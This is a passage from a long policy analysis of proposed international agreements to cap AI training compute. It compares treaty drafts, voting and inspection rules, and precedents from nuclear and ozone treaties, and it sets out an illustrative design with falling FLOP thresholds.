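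Bessent's wording leaves it unclear which military decisions should involve humans. In the interview quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he spoke first of "any military decisions" and then of "major military actions". Under the first version, a person would have to take part whenever a drone chose a target, while under the second a commander might approve an operation once and leave every later strike to the machines. Centrum.cz raises the same question and mentions a narrower pledge of November 2024, when President Biden and Xi agreed that humans must decide on the use of nuclear weapons.

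By 28 November neither government had explained how the new understanding would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). Another country would find it very hard to check compliance in any case, since a weapon can look the same whether or not a person approved its target. The understanding concerns how armies use AI, so it would not limit AI training even if both sides kept to it.

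China's commerce ministry had promised another round of the AI dialogue by the end of November. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen, but it is unclear whether Bessent and He held the promised round. Trump expects to see Xi again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to the Russian report *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (Argumenty i Fakty, 2026).

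### Would either government accept a limit?

Trump has repeatedly spoken against one. Before the September summit, he wrote that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" and claimed that China took the same position, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). In Shenzhen, he said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology, though VOA also quotes him as saying "we have to watch it".

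The day after the meeting, Trump told reporters that the two countries could develop safeguards together. In the same press conference he said, "Whoever wins SI wins", according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). He seems to accept cooperation on safety as long as it doesn't slow American companies down, which a training limit would do by design.

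Xi sounds more open to regulation. According to Xinhua, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), he told Trump that the two countries should prevent AI's security risks and keep AI under human control. China also wants the UN to have the central role in governing AI. In September a reporter asked whether the new incident channel was closer to the narrow American approach than to China's own. China's foreign ministry spokesman repeated the country's support for the UN and said it was also willing to talk to the United States directly, according to *AI合作机制偏美方思路？*, a Chinese-language report in Singapore's Lianhe Zaobao.

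China has also been building a wider coalition. Asia Times (2026) reports that 28 countries, mainly from the Global South, formed AI partnerships with China in Shanghai in July. But "human control" does not cap computation, and Xi did not commit China to a cap in any of his published remarks at the two summits. The two presidents' statements about regulation differ more than their commitments do.

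Their rivalry over chips continued throughout. The American licence rule for chips rented abroad came out three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and Trump said afterwards that he wouldn't let American companies build data centres abroad. If he enforced this, fewer countries would host large clusters, and an agreement could eventually need to include fewer host states. Companies from other countries could still build data centres abroad if they got the chips.

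### Acting in parallel

The United States and China could each make their own AI systems safer even if neither accepts a binding limit. Sheehan (2026), who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment, calls this "AI safety in parallel" in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*. He thinks agreements with real penalties are probably impossible at the moment, but he expects each country to reduce the risks because its own security requires it, whatever the other does.

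Through talks, each side could learn from the other. American researchers have more experience testing AI for dangerous abilities, such as designing new pathogens or evading human control, while Chinese officials have spent four years running a system of compulsory registration and testing. Talks would also give each government some idea of the other's precautions, so that neither assumes its rival has abandoned safety to win the race.

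Sharing test methods can also help a rival build the ability being tested for. Sheehan would share a technique that made models much safer and only slightly more capable, such as a hypothetical 25 per cent safer and 2 per cent more capable. Where direct technical exchange is too risky, officials could discuss their general approach to testing.

Sheehan doesn't ask either government to trust the other's promises. He thinks a long technical conversation shows whether officials understand a risk and have worked on it. This is useful evidence about what they might do, but weaker evidence about what they are doing. The Soviet scientists who made anthrax weapons, for example, understood anthrax very well. The proposal gives neither country a way to confirm that the other has run a test, acted on a bad result or stayed below a given amount of computation.

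Sheehan's proposal works best for precautions that a country would want even if its rival took none. Testing whether a model can help someone make pathogens is probably one of these, because an accident or a terrorist attack could hurt the country that built the model. But a country that stops a training run while its rival continues loses part of its lead. It would want to know that its rival had stopped too, and talks alone can't establish that. Sheehan treats binding agreements as a bonus and accepts that his approach may not be enough as the technology advances.

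He also warns against letting China trade promises on safety for looser American chip controls, because a government that takes precautions only as a concession won't take them seriously. The choice of Bessent and He makes such a trade harder to avoid, because they also negotiate over tariffs and minerals, and either could be tempted to add AI safety to the bargain.

### The empty stages

The table leaves out declarations by companies, which bind no state.

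| Arrangement | Who took part in deciding | What it limits | Who checks compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI summits | 28 countries and the EU at first; later more than 80 countries | Nothing binding | Nobody |
| UN dialogue and panel | All UN members | Nothing | Nobody; the panel reviews evidence |
| Council of Europe convention | 46 members, the EU and 11 other states | Public authorities' use of AI; companies' use as each party chooses | National bodies; parties report to one another |
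| Network of AI institutes | Nine countries and the EU | Nothing | Nobody; members test models |
| US-China dialogue and channel | Two | Nothing in the published texts | Nobody |

The scope stage is empty for training runs. Without a limit, the implementation stage has nothing to verify.

The closest thing to a working compute threshold is in the European Union's AI Act, a law of 27 states and not an arms control agreement. A company must notify the European Commission if it used more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train a general-purpose model for the European market. It must then assess and reduce the model's most serious risks, and the Commission can demand information or test the model. The rule also applies to American and Chinese developers that want European customers, although their governments had no vote on it. It doesn't limit how much compute a developer can use, and a developer that kept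 a model out of Europe would generally have nothing to report.

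## Who decides, who is bound and who inspects in the proposals for AI agreements?

Governments haven't agreed on a limit for training runs, but researchers have proposed some, and two of the proposals are complete treaty texts. These two share the same thresholds and much of their wording, but they put very different groups of states in charge.

### A treaty run by two governments

The more detailed text is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by a team at the research institute MIRI. Its drafters want nearly every state to join, but an Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, would set policy, adopt the budget and appoint the head of an agency called the Coalition Technical Body. The council would act only by consensus, and either member could veto the agency's decisions. Either could also keep a third state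 off the council, and any state they admitted would get its own veto. The drafters explain that an agreement can respond faster if fewer parties have to approve a change.

The draft bans any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need approval in advance, and smaller runs need none. Further training of an existing model may use at most 10²³ FLOP. The draft requires any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s to be in a declared and monitored site so that these limits can be enforced. The drafters estimate that 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴.

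These thresholds are very low. Developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, and almost any country with a well-equipped university would have a cluster to declare. The draft therefore doesn't need a short list of capable states, which would soon go out of date, but it requires monitoring nearly everybody.

The United States and China would do much of that monitoring. A French developer would need written approval for a run of 10²³ FLOP from an American and a Chinese inspector, both present at the site, and either could refuse. The agency would have to pass everything it learned to these two governments. Other parties would have no right to this information. They could use their own satellites and intelligence services, but would otherwise depend on what the council and the agency chose to share.

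Any party may request a challenge inspection of a suspicious site, and if the council approves, the host must open the site within 24 hours. The text does not exclude an accused council member from that decision, so the United States and China could each block inspections of their own sites. As a last resort, the draft also lets any party sabotage or bomb facilities where someone is developing superintelligence. The council reviews such attacks, but it could not condemn an American or Chinese one without the attacker's own vote.

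Amendments take effect for everyone once the United States and China agree on them. Other parties may make suggestions and attend a review conference every three years. This rule would be lawful, because a treaty can set its own amendment procedure. But a parliament that ratified the treaty would be accepting rules that two foreign governments could later rewrite.

The superintelligence draft doesn't specify which states would negotiate the final text or how many ratifications would bring it into force. Without a rule on ratifications, any negotiating state could hold up the treaty, so a treaty designed to have two vetoes could start with many more vetoes. For Taiwan, the drafters suggest copying an existing arrangement. Taiwan doesn't belong to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but the IAEA inspects its nuclear facilities under a three-way agreement with the United States.

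The drafters don't expect governments to sign all this at once. An appendix sketches a gradual route, which they call hypothetical. It begins with a joint declaration by the American and Chinese leaders that includes a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and other critical systems. The two governments then open secure channels between their officials, exchange confidential yearly reports on their most consequential AI systems, and announce very large training runs in advance. Other countries start making similar disclosures voluntarily. Negotiations on the limits begin only after that, while the United States and China test ways of checking how chips are used.

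The incident channel the two governments agreed on in September 2026 resembles a small part of this route. Advance notice of training runs would do more to prepare for a limit, because each side could compare the other's announcements with its own satellite data and analysts' findings.

### The same limits under an agency

The second text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is from the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence would kill everyone. The draft has the same thresholds for training runs and chip clusters, but puts an International Superintelligence Agency in charge of them. Every party has one vote in the agency's conference, which sets policy and adopts the budget. A 15-member council supervises the agency's staff. Five seats belong to the permanent members of the UN Security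 Council, and the conference elects states to the other ten for two-year terms.

No council member has a veto. Ten members make a quorum, and a majority of those present and voting can confirm a new threshold, so six governments could in principle change how much computation American companies may use. A challenge inspection needs votes from eight of the council's 15 members, and the agency's own staff carry it out. They keep the details of declared training runs confidential unless they find a violation, in which case every party receives enough information to judge the case for itself.

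The articles are almost impossible to change. Under Article XIV of the treaty proposed in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, any party may propose an amendment, but a third of the parties (64 if there are 190) must support considering it, and any single party can then reject it. This matters less than it would in most treaties, because the council can change the thresholds and many technical definitions without an amendment.

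Small countries would have good reason to prefer the book's draft to MIRI's, and the United States and China would have good reason to prefer the reverse. No limit can work without those two. The United States joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose council has no vetoes, but it had already decided to give up its chemical weapons. Its companies still want to train larger models, so it would probably demand more control over an AI agreement's rules.

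### Starting with chip producers and regulators

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes two institutions that build on existing national rules. An International AI Agency would set safety standards for training runs above roughly 10²⁶ FLOP and monitor whether countries followed them. Members of a Secure Chips Agreement would refuse to export large numbers of the most advanced AI chips to any state that the agency had not found compliant. A developer that passed the safety checks could go ahead with its training run, so neither institution would cap training. The compute threshold would rise over time so that it affected only a few of the world's largest companies.

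The chip agreement needs few members because the supply chain for advanced chips runs through the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Belfield notes that many steps in the chain have only one to three companies, while each item on the nuclear exporters' control list has six to 59 manufacturers. These five countries could therefore put pressure on every country that imports chips, including those with no vote on the standards. Belfield acknowledges that this could seem as unfair as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and expects large importers such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia to resent it.

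Belfield sees an advantage in including China in the agency, because a common forum would make governments less likely to undercut one another's safety rules. But Belfield thinks an agency of American allies is more likely, given China's objections to export controls and Western fears of espionage. That would exclude the only country close to the American frontier in AI. Withholding chips might limit the damage, and Belfield wrote that most assessments had found little smuggling. Epoch AI's later estimate of smuggling to China is much higher.

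Belfield sets no voting rules for the agency and expects it to grow slowly out of the AI summits and the network of government testing institutes, with data centre inspections coming last. The IAEA agreed on its model inspection agreement 13 years after it was founded. At that pace, more states would be able to exceed today's threshold long before the agency was in place.

In 2023 the political scientist Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an International AI Organisation, which, in Belfield's summary, would certify whole jurisdictions. Like the existing bodies for civil aviation and shipping, it would rely on indirect verification. It could cover 190 countries because it would mostly examine laws and regulators, but it might learn little about a government's secret project. Belfield sees certification and inspection as two ends of a spectrum. An agency could combine them by reviewing the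 laws of most countries and sending inspectors only to those with large clusters.

### Agreeing on norms before limits

A framework convention would let many states join before anyone had settled the details. Villalobos and Maas warn that many such conventions have been ineffective, so they want the first text to include firm duties wherever states already agree. Judging by what governments have signed so far, those duties might cover sharing evidence about risks and perhaps reporting incidents. A cap on training would have to wait for a later protocol.

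Joining the convention would not necessarily give a state a say over that protocol. Under the UN climate convention, for example, only the parties to a protocol take decisions under it. A state could therefore help write the general norm but later have no vote on the number used to put it into practice.

The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) predicts that several institutions with different members will govern AI, without a central authority. They would build scientific understanding, set standards, share AI's benefits and protect collective security. Some of this work suits bodies open to all states, but other parts may be possible only among countries that share values, have the relevant AI capabilities or can act quickly.

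In this arrangement, membership differs from task to task, and the members of a single agreement could also change between writing a rule and checking it. Bodies with different members can conflict. A scientific panel open to everyone might find that a threshold had become too high, but it couldn't require the small group that set the threshold to lower it. Carnegie Endowment researchers acknowledge that separate institutions can leave gaps, and that a government unhappy with one forum can look for a more favorable one.

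### The proposals by stage

| Proposal | Who decides | Who is bound | Who is inspected | Who inspects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence draft | US and China by consensus; no rule on who negotiates the text | All parties | Every party with a cluster above 16 H100s | US and China, with the agency; other parties by their own means |
| If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies | All parties in the conference; a 15-seat council by majority | All parties | Every party with a cluster above 16 H100s | The agency |
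| Belfield: agency | Members; no voting rules | Members, by safety standards with no cap | Frontier developers and large data centres | The agency |
| Belfield: chip agreement | Chip-producing states | Exporters directly; importers through their need for chips | Chip suppliers and data centres | Auditors; the agency judges compliance |
| Certification by jurisdiction | Not covered in Belfield's summary | Participating states | National laws and regulators | The organisation |
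| Villalobos and Maas | Members of the convention, then of each protocol | All members by general duties; some by protocols | Left to later protocols | Left to later protocols |
| Carnegie Endowment | Different groups for different tasks | Varies by institution | Varies by institution | Varies by institution |

The two treaty texts, the only proposals here with a fixed cap on training, bind nearly all states and make them subject to inspection. Both concentrate power in the decision stage. MIRI's draft gives that power to two states, while the book's draft shares it more widely. Neither draft has a large group of states write limits that bind only a few.

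### Start with few states or many?

James Lewis, writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), argues that "more participants make meaningful agreement less likely". Lewis was responding to calls for an agreement on AI and biological weapons, but the argument also applies to training limits. Lewis thinks an agreement needs the support of the major nuclear powers' leaders and would be of limited value without China. Lewis considers the UN too large to be a good place to start, and expects that Russia, Europe and perhaps India would also want to take part, which would make agreement harder.

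Gilligan's work on treaties suggests in reply that a hundred countries without large data centres might cause less trouble than one reluctant chip producer. Lewis's list also suits a limit on AI training poorly. It includes Russia, which has none of the leading AI developers, but leaves out South Korea and Taiwan, whose factories would need inspectors, and Malaysia, where a forbidden training run could take place.

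In a small negotiation, one party may also propose limits that constrain only the other. Lewis gives an example from talks on conventional weapons, in which China was careful to propose thresholds that covered American weapons but not its own. A limit of 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP on training runs would have a similar effect today, because no known site outside the United States could complete a run that large in 100 days. China could accept the limit while giving up little immediately, and American negotiators might reject it for that reason.

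Lewis considers any AI agreement premature, partly because nobody understands the technology well enough to set a threshold that will last. This is a serious objection to a fixed threshold, but a treaty could include a schedule for changing it. Lewis also thought China was unwilling to discuss AI's risks seriously with the United States. The two governments have since at least begun a formal dialogue.

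The argument for including many countries in the negotiations is partly about timing. A country with no large data centre gives up almost nothing by accepting a limit now, but will want more in return once it has spent billions on chips. Countries that help write the norm may also find it harder to dismiss as something the great powers imposed. Carnegie Endowment researchers add that wide participation on some issues can moderate rivalry, and they approve of Britain's decision to invite China to the Bletchley summit.

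The best argument against negotiating in a forum open to every government is the record of large forums. India was able to block the test ban text, and the AI summits have produced only voluntary declarations. Governments that want to delay or weaken an agreement can also join an open forum.

The objection to including many states is stronger when negotiators are setting a limit that some of them will find painful than when they are writing a general norm and the terms on which states will later come under the limit. A few states could therefore set the limit while many took part in writing the norm and the terms. The older arms control treaties give no close precedent for this.

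### An illustrative mixed design

The following illustrative design combines parts of these proposals with rules from older treaties. Nobody has proposed it in this form, and its numbers are examples.

Under a convention open to all states, no country should host training runs above a limit that others can check. All members negotiate the text, and they agree to declare their large data centres and to admit inspectors if another member challenges them.

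An annex sets the limit at 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, near today's frontier. It binds any member whose territory has enough chips to complete a tenth of such a run in 100 days, about 145,000 H100s. A state that joins the convention agrees in advance that the annex will bind it once it has that many chips. The limit and the chip threshold then fall each year to a third of their previous level, in line with the earlier estimate of how quickly developers learn to use less computation. Two thirds of the annex states can change this schedule, but only if the United States and China both agree.

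| Years from the start | Limit on one run (FLOP) | H100s needed to reach the limit in 100 days | H100s that bring a state into the annex |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 × 10²⁷ | 1,450,000 | 145,000 |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁷ | 480,000 | 48,000 |
| 2 | 5.6 × 10²⁶ | 160,000 | 16,000 |
| 3 | 1.9 × 10²⁶ | 54,000 | 5,400 |
| 4 | 6.2 × 10²⁵ | 18,000 | 1,800 |
| 5 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 6,000 | 600 |

The annex starts with a short list of states, but within five years it covers any member with 600 H100s. By then its scope is much closer to that of the two treaty texts.

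An agency inspects data centres in the annex states and factories in the chip-producing states, which include the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Taiwan takes part through a separate arrangement. For each annex state, the agency certifies to all members of the convention that the state is within the limit, that it is over the limit, or that the agency can't tell. Annex states and chip producers hold half the seats on the agency's board, and the other members elect states to fill the rest. A challenge inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the board vote against it, as under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

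### Four tests of the design

At first, a covert run would be hard to hide because it would need a site about as large as Colossus 2. If a member suspected an undeclared site, the accused state would need three quarters of the board to stop an inspection. The annex states and chip producers couldn't block the inspection by themselves. Under the superintelligence draft, the United States or China, if accused, could block an inspection alone.

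Detection gets harder as the limit falls. By the fifth year, satellites could miss a site big enough for a forbidden run, and the agency would depend mainly on its chip register, intelligence from members and people willing to report a violation.

A developer might also divide a run among countries outside the annex. A run split across four countries just below the entry size could reach the opening limit in about 250 days. The agency would therefore have to add up a developer's chips across countries, including those it does not routinely inspect.

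The design works fairly well when a new state crosses the threshold, provided that state has already joined the convention. Suppose a Gulf country passes the entry size after a few years of building. The annex would bind it without another negotiation, and the country would gain a vote on the schedule, as active newcomers do under the Antarctic Treaty. If each year its stock of chips grows 2.5-fold and the limit falls to a third of its previous level, the country will be able to exceed the limit about 14 months after entering the annex, so inspectors would have to be ready by then. A country that never joined the convention would not be bound, and a member could still withdraw when the annex became inconvenient.

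A blocked vote does less damage when the limit falls automatically. Suppose developers start to cut the computation needed for a given capability sixfold a year, and most annex states want a steeper schedule, but the United States or China refuses. After two years under the existing schedule, a developer could stay within the limit and train a model that would have needed four times the opening limit at the start. With a fixed limit, the developer could train one that would have needed 36 times the opening limit.

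In the superintelligence draft, the agency's director can lower a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless both council members approve it. The book's draft avoids that veto, though a great power that lost the vote might leave the treaty. The automatic schedule would make it harder to get the United States and China to sign, because both would have to accept from the start that either of them could keep the limit falling.

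Voting rules can't do much about the withdrawal of a major state. If China left, the remaining members would still have most of the world's chips and chip factories. But the limit would stop American companies from advancing while Chinese ones caught up, so the United States would probably abandon it as well. If the United States left first, China would have little reason to keep to the limit.

The convention and the agency could outlast the limit. Other members could continue to declare their chips and admit inspectors, just as members of the Chemical Weapons Convention kept making declarations and admitting inspectors after Syria broke it. But an agency that lost access to American data centres could check little more than a quarter of the world's AI computing power.

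## Would other states accept an agreement that only a few verify?

A country with no large data centre would give up almost nothing today by accepting a limit on training runs, but its government might still refuse. It would have no part in the inspections and would have to take other governments' word for the results. The first members would also keep the models they had already trained. If the country's own companies later wanted to train large models, foreign inspectors would hold them to a limit that the first members accepted only once they were ahead.

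The leading states can also complain that a hundred countries without frontier developers could vote for a strict limit whose burden would fall on others.

Whether a limit would make the leaders' advantage permanent depends on how it changes over time. Under a fixed limit, every member could train up to the same ceiling, so newcomers could catch up. Under a limit that falls to a third each year, as in the illustrative design, the result depends on how fast algorithms improve. If the computation needed for a given capability also falls to a third each year, the best permitted model stays equally capable. If it falls only 1.8-fold a year, then after three years the largest permitted run is worth

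1.8³ ÷ 3³ ≈ 0.22

of a run at the opening limit. A newcomer could not lawfully match a model that the founders had trained three years earlier and were still using.

### The dispute over disarmament

Members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) have argued about unequal duties for more than fifty years. Article VI commits every member to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the arms race and on nuclear disarmament, and NATO (2018) acknowledges that members disagree about what this requires. The article sets no deadline and appoints nobody to judge whether the negotiations are serious. In a non-binding 1996 opinion, the International Court of Justice said that states must also bring such negotiations to a conclusion.

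*A Broken Bargain?*, an analysis by the British disarmament think tank BASIC, argues that governments increasingly treat the ban on acquiring weapons and the duty to disarm as separate obligations. The nuclear powers press Iran and North Korea to show restraint while modernising their own arsenals. The UN's disarmament chief told the members in 2026 that it was wrong to assume the ban on acquiring weapons would survive without the duty to disarm.

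She was speaking at the treaty's Review Conference, where members meet about every five years to assess how the treaty is working. Diplomats from 130 states negotiated for four weeks in New York. On 22 May the conference's president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, announced that they could not agree and did not submit the eight-page draft for adoption. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that the United States insisted on a sentence saying Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Iran rejected the sentence and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its inspected facilities. The conference was the third in a row to end without an agreed document.

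Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, blames the conference's failure on a single regional issue, as in 2015 and 2022. In *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026), Chatham House agrees that Iran was the primary cause but thinks another dispute could easily have had the same result. By then the five nuclear-weapon states had forced out of the draft a call for them to begin disarmament negotiations and milder requests for transparency. Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) reports that a call for the United States and Russia to negotiate a successor to New START had also disappeared.

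The removals from the draft matter more here than the deadlock. If Iran and the United States had settled their quarrel, the conference could have adopted a document that required very little of the nuclear powers, and many people would have called it a success. Every member had a voice in the drafting, but the consensus rule let states remove criticism of themselves.

### A ban written without the states it targets

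Many non-nuclear states had already tried another approach by adopting the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons in 2017, which took effect in January 2021. According to the United Nations' *States Parties to Treaty on Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons*, the treaty forbids members to develop, test, possess or threaten to use nuclear weapons, or to host another country's.

The prohibition treaty's first review conference ended in New York on 4 December 2026. According to WPXI's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*, an Associated Press report, the treaty has 75 parties, and another 26 signatories and 46 observers attended. All nine nuclear-armed countries boycotted the meeting.

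This treaty is the closest real example of many states writing a limit that would constrain only a few. None of the states it was meant to constrain has joined, so it has removed no warheads. The president of the leading campaign group for the treaty credits the conference with some influence, citing a new British inquiry into veterans of nuclear tests and a wider French compensation law, but both concern past tests rather than current arsenals. A compute limit written entirely by countries without frontier AI developers would probably have as little effect on training.

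### Why most members stayed

*Looking Beyond the NPT Review Conference* (Wan, 2026) notes that, despite these complaints, no state has left the NPT since North Korea in 2003. The European Leadership Network points out that the treaty gained members after earlier conferences failed, and disputes the idea that non-nuclear states are always looking for a reason to arm. Most never planned to build a bomb, so they would gain little by leaving.

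For countries with dangerous neighbours, the treaty restrains those neighbours too, a benefit the nuclear powers can't take away. The Belfer Center says that states originally gave up nuclear weapons because their adversaries promised to do the same. A country that left in protest against the United States might free its own rival to seek nuclear weapons. Some members also have a nuclear-armed ally that has promised to defend them, which the Council on Foreign Relations describes as one way to prevent proliferation.

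Leaving the treaty is also risky, because other governments would suspect a weapons programme and might impose sanctions. Non-nuclear states once had a less risky way to apply pressure. The treaty's first term was only 25 years, so they could make an extension depend on disarmament. They lost that option in 1995, when members extended the treaty indefinitely.

Pretorius and Sauer (2022), in *When is it legitimate to abandon the NPT?*, warn against reading continued membership as approval, because states may comply out of self-interest, fear or habit. Using Albert Hirschman's distinction between *voice* (complaining from inside an organisation) and *exit*, they argue that non-nuclear states have tried voice and found it blocked, so leaving could be a legitimate way to push for a replacement that bans nuclear weapons for everyone. They note that a third of the international organisations founded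 since 1815 no longer exist. Their argument has persuaded no government to leave so far, but Wan sees a risk that the NPT will become irrelevant while keeping all its members.

A training limit would have one advantage over the NPT at the beginning, because it would restrict the most powerful states more than the rest. The United States and China would give up larger training runs and admit inspectors, while a country without large clusters would mostly receive reports.

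That might change, since advanced AI is worth money to almost everyone. A government that never wanted a bomb may well want an AI industry. The NPT's long survival is therefore weaker evidence about how an AI agreement would fare in its tenth year than in its first.

### Sharing the benefits

Article IV of the NPT supports the "fullest possible exchange" of peaceful nuclear technology, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT) at a Glance*. The results have disappointed many members. Chatham House's *Why a stalling NPT is a wake-up call for global security* (2023) reports that countries in the Global South still lack technologies such as radiological cancer treatment, and that programmes to spread them struggle to get development funding.

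An AI agreement could promise a specific amount of computing power instead of a principle. MIRI proposes giving members access to the coalition's computing clusters for socially useful work, with technical help and shared costs for poorer countries. One per cent of Colossus 2, for example, would provide the equivalent of 14,750 H100 chips. Members could use the clusters remotely under supervision, so inspectors wouldn't have more chips to check in those members' countries.

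But remote access leaves the recipient dependent on the host. The United States could cut off a country's access during an unrelated trade dispute, as it can now refuse a chip export licence. Spreading the reserved chips among several host countries and letting the agency allocate them would reduce this risk, but some governments will still insist on having their own chips.

### Votes that can change something

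States gain little from a seat in a meeting if the members under criticism can block every decision. The Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals makes blocking harder. Under an amendment adopted in 1990, members that can't reach consensus can tighten the limits on listed chemicals by a two-thirds vote, as long as the majority includes most of the developing countries voting and most of the other countries voting. The change then binds all members without new ratifications.

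An AI agreement could require decisions to win separate majorities among states with large clusters and states without them. Neither group could then impose or loosen a limit alone, which answers the leading states' complaint that other countries give up nothing when they vote for limits. But the United States and China would each lose a veto, and either might refuse to join on those terms. They could keep a veto over the limit while the separate majorities decided less sensitive matters, such as the agency's budget, the contents of its reports and the sharing of benefits.

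### The right to request an inspection

A right to demand inspections could go unused in an AI agreement, as it has under the Chemical Weapons Convention, especially if small countries feared retaliation from China or the United States.

The right would be more useful with less drastic steps before it. A member could confidentially ask the agency to explain a discrepancy, such as a shipment of chips that never appeared in the register. The agency could buy satellite images, question the government concerned, and request an inspection in its own name if the answers were poor. MIRI's plan also draws on intelligence that members share. A country without its own spies would benefit only if the agency could act on that intelligence without the implicated state's permission.

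### Reports for every member

At the 2026 conference, Iran could stop its fellow members from agreeing on a sentence about Iran. If a certified report needed the members' approval, a state over the limit could block it in the same way. The agency's staff should therefore issue the result themselves, and the board should vote only on how to respond.

The original text of the agreement also has to include the duty to report. The nuclear-weapon states resisted later requests to disclose more, and American and Chinese officials would probably do the same. A useful report would list how many sites the inspectors visited, how much chip time they could not account for, and where a host had refused access. It would reveal less than the operators' logs, but would still let a country outside the inspections see whether "compliant" meant that the inspectors had checked nearly everything or very little.

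### A criterion in place of a list

The NPT defines nuclear-weapon states in general terms, but its cut-off date means that no more states can qualify. India or Brazil would see an AI agreement that named the United States and China as its inspectors in much the same way. If the agreement instead set a published criterion for inspectors, such as the number of chips on a state's territory, any country that met it would qualify.

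A criterion can be unfair too, if its authors choose a number that suits them. A state that wants a seat on the board might also build a cluster just to qualify. The agreement can avoid this by making inspections automatic for any state that crosses the line but requiring it to win an election for the seat. It is harder to stop a state that dislikes inspections from keeping its clusters just below the line, and inspectors would at least need to sample sites there.

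### How the Montreal Protocol grew

By September 2009 every member of the United Nations had ratified the Montreal Protocol, which began with 29 states and the European Community. Its drafters and early members used three main tools to bring in the rest.

Article 4 of the Montreal Protocol made it economically costly for states to stay out. Members had to ban imports of the main listed chemicals from non-members from 1 January 1990, and exports to them from 1993. A non-member could avoid these bans if it submitted data and a meeting of the parties found that it was obeying the limits.

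Article 5 let a developing country delay its cuts by ten years if it used less than 0.3 kilograms of the main chemicals per person per year. Richer members had to end nearly all production and use of chlorofluorocarbons by 1996, while these developing countries had until 2010.

In 1990, members added a fund to help developing countries switch to other chemicals. It had $160 million for its first three years, with another $80 million available if China and India joined. China did so in 1991 and India in 1992. This conditional money, a third of the possible budget, resembled the side deals that Thompson and Verdier describe. The separate effects of the three tools are difficult to measure because they operated together while companies were also developing substitutes.

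The trade measures would transfer well to AI, because a few countries make nearly all the advanced chips. The exemption for non-members that comply would also be useful, because a government that didn't want to sign a treaty led by the United States and China could still buy chips if it let the inspectors in.

The ozone agreement's grace period would work badly for AI. Ozone damage depends on the total that all countries emit, so small users could continue for a while without ruining the result. But one forbidden training run might produce the model that an AI agreement exists to prevent. A ten-year delay would also be far too long. If the computation needed for a given capability fell threefold each year, it would fall about 59,000-fold over that period. New members could have some months to register their chips and train inspectors, but the limit on training would have to apply from the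 day they joined.

A fund could pay for monitoring in poorer countries and for their access to permitted models. The ozone fund paid for a switch to equally good substitutes, but an AI fund couldn't do the same because companies have no close substitute for a larger training run.

### A coalition that controls the chips

MIRI argues that a coalition of the United States, China and the countries that control the chip supply could make a limit work even if many other countries never join. Members would stop selling chips and manufacturing equipment to outsiders, prevent outsiders from renting the coalition's clusters for forbidden work, and forbid their own citizens to help with such work anywhere. Meanwhile, the outsiders' existing chips would wear out or become obsolete.

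Chip wear would not delay an outsider much. In the earlier estimate, an outsider with 29,000 H100s and no new supply catches up with a limit near today's frontier in 3.6 years, if the computation needed falls threefold a year. If the outsider also loses a fifth of its chips every year, its effective capacity still grows 2.4-fold a year (3 × 0.8), and it catches up in about 4.5 years.

For states that remain outside the agreement, MIRI proposes bans on imports of their AI services, sanctions, and finally sabotage or destruction of projects that approach superintelligence. Economic pressure would probably work on many of these states because, according to MIRI, most countries with large numbers of advanced chips depend heavily on trade with the United States, China or both. The ozone agreement's trade measures are an encouraging precedent, although they came with a grace period and were soon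 followed by funding.

The case for harsher pressure is much weaker. MIRI cites North Korea and Iran as examples of how the world can deal with states that seek dangerous technology. But North Korea built the bomb despite severe sanctions, and inspectors have been unable to account for Iran's enriched uranium since the attacks on the country. The attacks were also one of the grievances that divided the 2026 Review Conference, so force against one state made agreement among the others harder.

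Coalition members also can't give themselves a legal right to bomb a country that never accepted their treaty. They would have to rely on the general law of self-defence or on the Security Council. Seeing this, some other small states might conclude that they needed their own chips or a powerful protector.

MIRI concedes that a pause without global coverage can't remove the danger completely, and that every outsider adds to the cost of monitoring. A chip coalition therefore looks much more useful as a way to gain time to persuade the others than as a permanent arrangement.

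### Ending the agreement or leaving it

Finke examines how governments might agree to relax or end a limit on training runs. The paper assumes that the NATO members and China sign, while some less capable countries stay out. Those 33 signatories include many states without a frontier developer, but not Japan, South Korea, Taiwan or Malaysia.

None of the earlier agreements in Finke's survey sets conditions for ending the whole treaty because it has succeeded. Their exit provisions mostly deal with members that want to leave early.

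| Agreement | Notice a member must give | Members that have left |
|---|---|---|
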